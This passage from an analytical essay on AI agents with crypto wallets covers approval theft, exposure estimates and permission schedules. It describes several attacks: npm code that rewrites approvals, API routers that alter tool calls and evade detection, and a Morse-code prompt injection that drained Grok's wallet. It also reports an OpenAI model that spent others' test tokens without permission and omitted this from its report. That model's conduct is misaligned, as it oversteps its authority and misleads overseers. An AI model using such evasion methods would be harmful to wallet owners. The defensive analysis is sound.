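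This was the clearest approval theft between September and early December 2026. Totals for the period don't show how many others there were. *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (Rivas, 2026) reports that the security company CertiK counted $268.2 million in losses that month, including $207.6 million, or 77%, from wallet breaches. But a wallet breach isn't necessarily an approval theft, because a thief who has stolen a wallet's key doesn't need an approval.

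### Approvals altered before signing

The largest single loss cited in this debate came from altered instructions. An attacker tampered with Badger's website in 2021 and took $120 million, according to Wang and colleagues. That is nearly twice the total lost in all 22 contract incidents that Ruaro and colleagues counted.

Attackers still tamper with websites. White reports in *Polymarket users' funds stolen, again* that customers of Polymarket, a prediction market, lost almost $3 million in June 2026 after someone injected a malicious script into its site. They lost another $2.65 million in October, which Polymarket blamed on an outside provider. White doesn't mention approvals, so neither theft counts as evidence about them.

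In September 2025, an attacker used a fake security e-mail to trick the developer Josh Junon into giving up control of an account on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. To reach many websites at once, the attacker then published malicious versions of packages that other developers build into their own software. One of these packages, `color`, had about 32 million downloads a week.

The code did change approvals. fasterthanli.me's *color npm package compromised*, an analysis from the same day, lists the calls it intercepted in a user's browser:

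| Call | Change to the address | Change to the amount |
|---|---|---|
| `approve` | Attacker becomes the spender | Raised to the maximum |
| `permit` | Attacker becomes the spender | Raised to the maximum |
| `transfer` | Attacker becomes the recipient | None |
| `transferFrom` | Attacker becomes the recipient | None |

Suppose an agent in the example used a website with this code. At step 4 it would request an approval of 12,000 USDC for the real router, but the code would change this to an unlimited approval for the thief before the request reached the wallet. All 17,000 USDC would then be at risk, although the agent had chosen the right spender and an exact amount. If the swap failed and the agent tried again from the same page, the code would change the new approval too.

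This would have required the website's developers to install a bad package and publish a new version of the site, and users to then make a transaction there. fasterthanli.me's analysis reports no thefts. It also suggests that the code targeted browsers, not servers, so an agent that builds its transactions on a server would probably not have been affected. The incident is strong evidence that attackers want to redirect approvals, but it provides little evidence of how often they succeed.

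### Services between the agent and the model

An agent's instructions can also change between the model and the agent's software. Many agents reach their models through an API router (unrelated to an exchange's router contract), a service that provides access to several companies' models at a single address. The API router receives the model's request to use a tool, such as a shell or a wallet, and passes it to the agent's software, which carries it out.

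*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that an API router can read the whole exchange, and that an agent can't tell whether a reply came from the model or is a substitute. The damage depends on what the agent's tools can reach.

For *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 of these services. They bought access to 28 through Taobao and other online shops, and found 400 free ones in public communities. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, the researchers ran a coding agent through each service in an isolated environment and carried out every tool call that came back.

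Nine services, one paid and eight free, had inserted malicious code. Two of them tried to avoid detection. One waited until it had handled 50 requests, and the other acted only when the agent was working without human confirmation on projects written in Rust or Go. An afternoon's trial of either service might therefore not have revealed the problem to the agent's owner.

Some of the other services only had to read the traffic. Seventeen used cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one stole ether with a planted private key. A server wallet would prevent the ether theft, but it wouldn't prevent an API router from changing the address in a tool call.

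Nine of 428 services is about 2%, but that rate doesn't apply to an ordinary agent. The researchers deliberately looked at cheap and free resellers, while many agents connect directly to the model's developer. The nine services replaced commands and software packages rather than token approvals, but the technique would carry over easily, since swapping one address for another in a wallet request is simpler than writing a malicious command.

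Choosing an honest API router doesn't fully protect customers, because it may send their requests through other routers they can't see. To test this, Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured relays, and other services began sending real traffic through them, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*. The relays carried 440 coding sessions, 401 of them running without human confirmation, and exposed 99 credentials. In March 2026, attackers also got malicious code into LiteLLM, a widely used API router, where it could read every request and response on the affected systems.

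Better training can't fix this, because the model may already have given the right answer. Having a second model review the approval may not help either. If the agent reaches both models through the same API router, the router can change the approval and then change the reviewer's reply from "reject" to "allow".

Liu and colleagues tested three agent-side defenses: rules that block anything they don't expressly permit, a scan for unusual replies, and a log that nobody can edit afterwards. Help Net Security points out that controls like these inspect a tool call but don't establish that the model wrote it. This gap is serious for a coding agent, whose next command could be almost anything. It matters less for an approval with a known spender, because a smart account's address list can block the thief's address no matter who inserted it.

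### Agents that moved money themselves

In the best-documented theft from an AI agent, in May 2026, an attacker took tokens from a wallet belonging to Grok, xAI's chatbot, without using an approval. A service called Bankr had created the wallet automatically, and Bankr's bot carried out commands it found in Grok's public posts on X.

According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the attacker first sent the wallet an NFT that unlocked its transfer tools. The attacker then posted a message in Morse code. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that Grok translated the message into plain English in a public reply, and Bankr's bot treated the reply as an order. The original message has been deleted, so this part of the story is based on other people's posts.

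OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) reports a loss of 3 billion DRB tokens, worth $150,000 to $200,000. Bankr says about 80% of the money was returned.

A more careful Grok might have refused to translate the message, but translating Morse code is a normal thing to ask of a chatbot. The more serious mistake was letting a public reply authorize a payment. A list of permitted recipients would have stopped the transfer even if both bots had behaved the same way.

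Agents have also lost money without an attacker. Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* mentions a bot, built by an OpenAI developer, that misread a transfer request and sent its entire holding of a memecoin, worth $250,000, to a stranger. The site attributes the mistake to a coding error.

An agent can exceed its authority even when its task is going well. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that in June 2026 an OpenAI model needed to pay fees on an Ethereum test network, so it checked 362 addresses linked to publicly known recovery phrases and spent someone else's test tokens without permission. The model left this out of its final report, and OpenAI discovered it in an audit three months later.

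No public report up to early December 2026 appears to confirm a case in which an AI agent lost its owner's money by approving the wrong spender. This is only slightly reassuring, because agents have had substantial wallets for only a short time, and a victim may not know whether the agent, the website or the API router supplied the wrong address.

### How the evidence compares

When a contract fails, the blockchain records the approval, the theft and the amount stolen, so anyone can check, for example, that SwapNet's users approved SwapNet. The blockchain doesn't record what an owner told an agent or what the agent read, so researchers have to create test cases for failures of the agent's instruction. The injection benchmarks do this, but they count successful attacks instead of dollars lost.

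This does not show that contracts cause most of the losses. The contract cases described here add up to about $80 million: the $65 million counted by Ruaro and colleagues, SwapNet's $13.43 million and the $1.78 million in WETH from Magic Eden's users. The Badger theft alone cost more, but its victims were people using a website, and it was one unusually large theft five years ago. Without it, the published figures would strongly suggest that contracts cause most of the losses.

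A rough calculation shows what is missing. Suppose an agent keeps k approvals open, each with a chance c of being abused in a given year. It also runs n workflows a year, meets an attack in a share a of them, and falls for a share s of those attacks. If every failure costs the same, the two risks are equal when

k × c = n × a × s

If each of ten open approvals has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being exploited in a year, the left side is 1% a year. If the agent runs 250 workflows in that year, the right side reaches 1% when a × s is one in 25,000. The one-in-a-thousand figure comes from OSPREY, which measured how many contracts had a flaw, not how many thieves exploit in a year, so it only gives a rough scale.

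In recent tests of strong models, s was around 2% when the attacker had several tries. At that rate, a would have to be only one in 500 for bad instructions to pose as much risk as the agent's ten open approvals. An agent would reach that level if it met one serious attack every two years.

Benchmarks measure s carefully but provide almost no information about a. The study of API routers comes closer to measuring a because it tests for attacks in services that agents really use, but it measures the share of services that misbehave rather than the share of workflows they affect. The left side would be almost zero for an agent with no open approvals between steps. An agent that reads strangers' messages all day would have a much higher value of a than one that only checks prices.

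### Records that would settle the question

Investigators usually publish the amount stolen and the flaw in the code. To compare failed contracts with failed instructions, they would also need to record:

- **The intended spender.** This would separate abused approvals from redirected ones.
- **The source of the address.** It might have come from the model, its memory, a website, an API router or the wallet's software. Logs at each point would show where it changed.
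- **The time from approval to theft.** A theft within seconds calls for atomic batches, while expiry dates would prevent one that happens two years later.
- **The amount the step needed.** Comparing this with the approved amount and the loss would show how much an exact approval would have saved.
- **Who prepared the transaction.** An agent's transaction often looks the same on the blockchain as one its owner made by hand.

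Researchers would also need to know how many workflows agents complete safely. Ten thefts would be alarming among 10,000 workflows but much less so among 100 million. Wallet companies could publish these totals without revealing individual customers' instructions.

The agent's own account can't reliably replace logs, as the omission in OpenAI's test-wallet case shows. Independently recording the request when it leaves the model and again when it reaches the wallet would reveal a changed address, even if the agent didn't notice it.

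Approvals that expire sooner would deserve priority if such records showed that most of the money stolen from agents' wallets went through spenders the owners intended. If most of it went through addresses the owners did not choose, wallet developers should first fix how agents obtain and check spender addresses.

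## Whether safe steps add up to a safe workflow

Until such records exist, an owner has to plan for both failed contracts and failed instructions, usually by putting a limit on each step. Those limits don't always limit the total loss. Suppose the account caps the swap approval at 12,000 USDC and a later approval for repaying the loan at another 12,000. If the agent grants both to a thief while the wallet holds 17,000 USDC, each approval stays within its cap, but together they cover the full 17,000, including 5,000 that neither step needed at that point.

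Mao and colleagues note that authorization rules check one transaction at a time, so an agent can exceed the intended total by repeating valid transactions or splitting a large one. Several agents can also together exceed that total while each stays within its own limit.

### Exposure

An owner can estimate the most that bad approvals could cost over a whole workflow:

E = Σₜ pₜ × min(Aₜ, Fₜ) + D

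For each token t, pₜ is its price, Aₜ is the total amount approved for bad spenders, and Fₜ is the balance that passes through the wallet while those approvals are open. D is the amount the agent may still borrow. Fₜ excludes future loans because D already includes them.

The risk from an approval depends more on the tokens that pass through the wallet than on its balance on any given day. Sheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Cleanup, Fast Extraction*, followed 403 approvals for 30 days after six security incidents. The approved application spent tokens through 49 of them. For 31 of those 49, either the allowance or the balance was zero on day 30, so a check on that day would have found nothing at risk. In a separate case, 1.4 WETH entered a wallet and left through an old approval in the same block. The wallet held no WETH at the end of that block or the one before.

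Suppose the thief already had an unlimited USDC approval when the example began. The wallet holds 5,000 USDC, and the agent can borrow up to 18,750 once it deposits the WETH, so E is $23,750. After the agent borrows 12,000, the wallet holds 17,000 and the agent can borrow another 6,750. E is still $23,750, because the loan only moved money from D to the wallet.

The formula gives an upper limit on the loss. D counts in full only if a bad approval can cover the new loan or the agent can sign another approval. The sum can also count the same money twice, first as USDC and then as the staking tokens it bought. Since owners don't know in advance which spenders are bad, the cautious approach is to treat them all as bad.

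The sum should also include receipt tokens. A permission that covers a whole account, such as Morpho's, has no stated limit, so the owner should count everything in the position.

### How limits fail to add up

**Steps share a token.** The two approvals above add up to 24,000 USDC, but the thief can take only the 17,000 in the wallet. That is more than either limit and less than their sum, so the owner can't judge the amount at risk from a single limit or from the total.

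**Retries can expose more than the cap.** A cap of 12,000 per approval applies separately to each approval. If the agent approves the same address twice before anyone spends the first allowance, only 12,000 is exposed, because the second approval overwrites the first. But if the thief has already spent the first allowance, or the second approval goes to a different address, the amounts add up.

Agents often have innocent reasons to retry. Mao and colleagues point out that an agent may see a delayed or inconsistent blockchain state and repeat a payment that is already on its way. In the EVM-QuestBench tests by Yang and colleagues, multi-step tasks needed an average of 3.3 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used 3.8 rounds and the four weakest models used nearly seven, although these counts include harmless queries as well as repeated transactions.

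Checking each signature separately doesn't establish that the whole workflow is safe. When You and colleagues tested 30 pairs of signatures that each paid for one purchase twice, every simpler check they applied accepted all 30 pairs. Their checker caught them by adding the amounts together. They proved that this method works for two independent payments, but a separate proof is needed when one signature enables another, as in the example workflow, where the loan supplies the money for the swap.

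**Borrowing has no cap of its own.** A limit of 12,000 USDC per loan still allows the second loan of 6,750 USDC. The lender's limit isn't a fixed cap either, because it rises with the price of the collateral. If ether went from $2,500 to $3,000, the agent could borrow another 10,500 USDC instead of 6,750. A cap on outstanding debt is better, but it still lets the agent borrow again whenever it repays a loan.

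Bartoletti, Marchesin and Zunino (2026) study a similar question about contracts in *A formal framework for the economic security of DeFi compositions*. They call a new contract safe to combine with existing ones if attackers can't take more from it by also using the others. They prove that this holds if attackers can't change what the new contract observes and token flows meet certain conditions.

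Priyadarshini and Bartoletti (2025), in *A quantitative notion of economic security for smart contract compositions*, measure how far a combination falls short:

interference = 1 − (loss using the new contract alone ÷ loss using the others too)

One of their examples is a lending protocol that takes its prices from an exchange. An attacker can push up a token's price on the exchange, deposit that token and borrow more than it is really worth, even if neither contract has a bug.

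The measure applies to contracts, but it can give a rough estimate of interference within a wallet. A wrong approval for the swap costs $12,000 by itself and $23,750 when the agent retries and borrows again. The interference is 1 − 12,000 ÷ 23,750, or about 0.49. Roughly half the loss occurs only because the swap shares a wallet with the owner's savings and the ability to borrow.

### A permission schedule for the example

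Before the agent starts, the owner can write down what each call may do. This schedule assumes that all seven calls run in one atomic batch, that the staking token costs $4, and that the vault issues one share per token.

| Step | Contract and method | Token | Maximum | Spender or recipient | Expires | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WETH: `approve` | WETH | 10 | Lending pool | End of batch | Pool's allowance is zero |
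| 2 | Pool: `supply` | WETH | 10 | Owner's wallet | 10 minutes | Wallet gains 10 aWETH |
| 3 | Pool: `borrow` | USDC | 12,000 in total | Owner's wallet | 10 minutes, one use | Debt is at most 12,000, health factor at least 1.6 |
| 4 | USDC: `approve` | USDC | 12,000 | Router | End of batch | Router's allowance is zero |
| 5 | Router: `swap` | USDC | 12,000 | Owner's wallet | 10 minutes | Swap returns at least 2,960.1 staking tokens, 5,000 USDC remains |
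| 6 | Staking token: `approve` | Staking token | 2,960.1 | Vault | End of batch | Vault's allowance is zero |
| 7 | Vault: `deposit` | Staking token | 2,960.1 | Owner's wallet | 10 minutes | Wallet gains at least 2,960 shares |

The approvals at steps 1, 4 and 6 end with the batch because it resets any remaining allowance. Step 6 uses the guaranteed minimum from the swap, so up to 29.9 staking tokens, worth about $120, may stay in the wallet.

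The later steps help check the earlier ones. If the agent mistakes the thief's contract for the router, no staking tokens arrive, so the deposit fails, which cancels the loan and the approvals. The last row can't protect against a malicious vault, which could issue 2,960 worthless shares. To limit that risk, the owner has to choose the vault carefully or put less money in it.

As with an account's address list, the addresses and minimum amounts must come from a source the agent can't edit.

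### Limits on the whole workflow

Three rules should apply to the workflow as a whole, however many transactions or sessions it takes.

The owner might set a loss budget of $500 to cover fees, price changes and mistakes. Suppose the agent submits two trades at once, each of which could lose $300. If the wallet checks both before recording either, both pass and the total loss can reach $600. *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that spend money, avoids this by checking the budget and reserving the amount in a single step. Once $300 is reserved for the first trade, only $200 remains, so the second fails the check.

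If several policies apply to an agent, *AESP* approves any action that at least one of them permits. A permissive policy left over from an earlier job could therefore override a strict one written for this workflow, a weakness that an owner should avoid copying. *AESP* requires a person to authorize any change that broadens an agent's permissions, but the old policy may already have that authorization.

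A total budget can replace some of the smaller limits. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of an agent that arranges a trip for at most 2,000 euros, including fees, and decides how to divide the money. Their contract counts spending when the agent commits to it, before the money leaves.

A **debt cap** should cover everything the agent borrows during the workflow. Aave's contracts can enforce a cap of 12,000 USDC through the credit delegation described earlier. With delegation, the loan goes to the agent's account, where the remaining steps run.

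The agent can retry queries freely because they don't need a signature. Before it signs a second approval, it should read the first allowance, revoke whatever remains, and compare the spender's address with the one in the schedule. If the addresses differ, the workflow should stop.

### The stop procedure

When something goes wrong, the order of the repairs matters:

1. **Cut off the agent.** Cancel its delegations and borrowing rights, and invalidate any signed transactions it still holds. You and colleagues point out that such a transaction works until the account uses its sequence number, and anyone who has a copy can send it.
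2. **Revoke the approvals.** Set every allowance to zero, including those inside Permit2 and those for receipt tokens. Each blockchain keeps its own allowances, so the owner has to do this on every chain the agent used.
3. **Read the allowances again.** An empty wallet doesn't prove that the approvals are gone.
4. **Repay the loan.** The owner can withdraw the staking tokens from the vault, sell them under a fresh schedule and repay. If liquidation is close, it's safer to repay directly from another wallet straight away, even before step 2 is complete.
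5. **Withdraw the collateral to a new wallet.** MetaMask notes that a full withdrawal fails if any debt remains, so the repayment must include interest.

The procedure needs a complete list of permissions, which a contract can't always get. In Aave V4, for example, a contract can check whether the owner has authorized a particular position manager, but it can't retrieve a list of all the authorized managers. Aave's software tools provide that list, but a log of everything the agent signed would also cover other protocols.

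People are slow to revoke approvals. One incident that Sheng and colleagues studied involved Unibot, a service for trading tokens. In their sample of 44 open approvals, owners took 5 hours and 35 minutes after the public disclosure to revoke half, and almost 21 hours to revoke the last. One wallet's owner bought back the stolen token twice before revoking the approval. The attacker took it again after 60 seconds the first time and 84 seconds the second.

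An owner shouldn't delay revoking an approval just because a project says it has fixed the problem. In hindsight, Sheng and colleagues could confirm that most of the approvals they followed no longer exposed anyone to the original flaw, because the project had closed the affected function. But using only evidence they could show was available at the time, they couldn't clear any additional approvals.

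The agent may have crashed or be under an attacker's influence, so a separate program should be able to start the procedure. That program could have permission to revoke approvals but not grant them, and it would need no special permission to repay an Aave loan, since Aave lets anyone repay a loan with their own money.

A false alarm is fairly cheap, because even if the swap has already happened, reversing it costs about $40 plus gas at the example's prices. One wrongful loan of 6,750 USDC would cost as much as about 170 such reversals, before gas. An attacker could still trigger false alarms deliberately, so the agent should wait for the owner before it starts again.

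### A comparison of the designs

The table gives the worst loss for each design when it is the owner's only protection. The figures rest on these assumptions:

- The agent has deposited the WETH and borrowed 12,000 USDC, so the wallet holds 17,000. Prices stay constant.
- The flawed router carries out swaps correctly, but its flaw lets outsiders spend any allowance it holds between transactions.
- When the agent chooses the wrong spender, it uses the thief's contract for both the approval and the swap.
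- An attacker who alters a request can change all of it, including the amount, but can't change rules the owner set earlier.
- The delegation contains the right addresses and allows only one loan, but the agent sends the approval and swap separately. The named recipient is a forwarder contract that works correctly.
- The post-conditions come from the schedule, scaled to the size of each swap, and count debt as a loss. The wallet refuses to sign `permit` messages.
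- The figures leave out losses from bad swap prices, except in the last row.

| Design | Flawed router | Wrong spender chosen by the agent | Spender altered before signing | Wrong spender and repeated borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited approval | $17,000 | $17,000 | $17,000 | $23,750 |
| Exact approval | $12,000 | $12,000 | $17,000 | $23,750 |
| Atomic batch with reset | $0 | $12,000 | $17,000 | $23,750 |
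| Delegation | $12,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Named recipient | $0 | $12,000 | $17,000 | $23,750 |
| Post-conditions | $160 | $160 | $160 | $250 |

An exact approval doesn't help in the third column because the attacker can raise the amount before the wallet signs, as the malicious npm code did. Naming the recipient doesn't help there either if the wallet signs whatever name it receives. If the wallet first compares the name and amount with the owner's mandate, the last three figures in that row fall to zero.

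The $160 is the difference between 12,000 USDC and the value of the 2,960.1 staking tokens the swap must return. A thief's contract could deliver exactly that minimum and keep the rest. Doing the same with the second loan of 6,750 USDC would bring the total to about $250. If the post-conditions ignored debt, the thief could take that whole loan, for a total of $6,910.

Under these assumptions, using a delegation with an atomic batch cuts the loss to zero in every column. The delegation blocks wrong spenders and extra loans, and the batch leaves outsiders no time to exploit the router's flaw. If the owner's list contains the thief's address, the loss returns to $12,000 in the last three columns, and adding post-conditions would reduce it to $160.

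### Workflows that can't be atomic

Some workflows have to wait for other people, another blockchain or a price change. Their steps can't all run in one batch, so during the wait an approval stays open or the owner can't access their money.

**Withdrawal queues.** A vault may take days to return a deposit. The owner's claim and the loan both stay open until the vault pays, but the agent doesn't need a token approval during the wait. The owner's wallet can request the withdrawal itself and fix its own address as the recipient.

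Letting the agent manage the request through an approval of the vault shares can be risky. *Any allowance allows unlimited withdrawal changes*, a finding from Zellic's audit of the Ostium protocol, concerns a vault that used one allowance for transferring shares, requesting withdrawals and cancelling those requests. A single number can't track all three. Zellic's suggestions included letting only the owner make or cancel requests.

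The owner also needs a way to protect the loan without relying on the money in the queue. Repaying part of the loan with the idle 5,000 USDC would reduce the debt to 7,000 and lower the WETH price that triggers liquidation from $1,500 to $875.

When the agent sends tokens to another blockchain through a bridge, the approval can end with the deposit, but the tokens are in transit until the bridge releases them. A post-condition can't check their arrival because it happens on the other chain, so the owner needs an exception like the one Ghosh's guard requires.

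That exception should fix the bridge's address, the owner's address on the other chain and the amount. The owner can also limit how much is in transit. If the agent sends 12,000 USDC in four transfers of 3,000 and waits for each to arrive, a fake bridge can take only 3,000. This requires three extra deposits and takes more time. The agent must treat a late transfer as pending, because a retry would put another 3,000 at risk.

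An order on CoW Protocol needs an approval from the moment the agent posts it until someone fills it or it expires. The approval should cover only the amount for sale, and a separate program should revoke it when the order ends. A temporary approval would end too soon. An approval with a set expiry time, as in the proposal debated on the Ethereum forum, would fit better if the token supported it.

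An agent might post the same 12,000 USDC order on two exchanges and take whichever fills first. If the wallet holds 17,000 USDC, filling one order leaves too little for the other. But the other order could still fill when enough USDC arrives, perhaps from a sale meant to repay the loan. The wallet can prevent this by reserving the full amount for the first order posted and refusing the second until the first expires or the agent cancels it.

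An owner may want a program to repay part of the loan if the price of ether drops. Approving the program to spend the main wallet's USDC would leave that wallet exposed for as long as the loan lasts. In Aave V4, a contract that repays with its own money doesn't need a spending or borrowing allowance from the owner, so the owner can put a fixed reserve in a separate account.

In the example, if WETH fell to $1,600, the health factor would be about 1.07. Repaying 3,000 USDC would raise it to 1.42 and lower the liquidation price to $1,125. The program could lose at most its 3,000 USDC reserve.

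A program that sells collateral to repay the loan needs more access. Aave sends the withdrawn tokens to the program, so the owner has to trust it to repay the loan with them. An allowance of 2 WETH would expose $5,000 at the starting price.

### The cost of the limits

Strict limits block some legitimate work. In Ghosh's sessions of 200 harmless transactions, 183 passed. The budget blocked nine, the guard refused another four that were large swaps, and four more would have failed anyway. When Ghosh let exchange prices move away from the guard's reference prices, only 155 passed.

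If the staking token's price rises by more than 1% before the scheduled batch runs, the whole workflow fails and the agent needs a new quote. A wider tolerance would prevent some of these failures but let a thief take more money. At 3%, the thief's contract could cost the owner about $400 instead of $160.

Gas is a smaller problem for a workflow of this size. Sending the seven calls together avoids six base charges, which saves 126,000 gas, about three times what Ghosh's checks add to a typical batch. Resets and permission contracts use up part of that saving.

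The 13 unnecessary refusals in Ghosh's sessions are 6.5% of the total. If each one cost the owner $20 worth of time, the average would be $1.30 per workflow. That would be worth paying if it prevented a $12,000 loss more than about once in 9,000 workflows. For a $50 trade, it would have to prevent a loss more than about once in 38 workflows, so an exact approval from a wallet that holds little else is probably enough.
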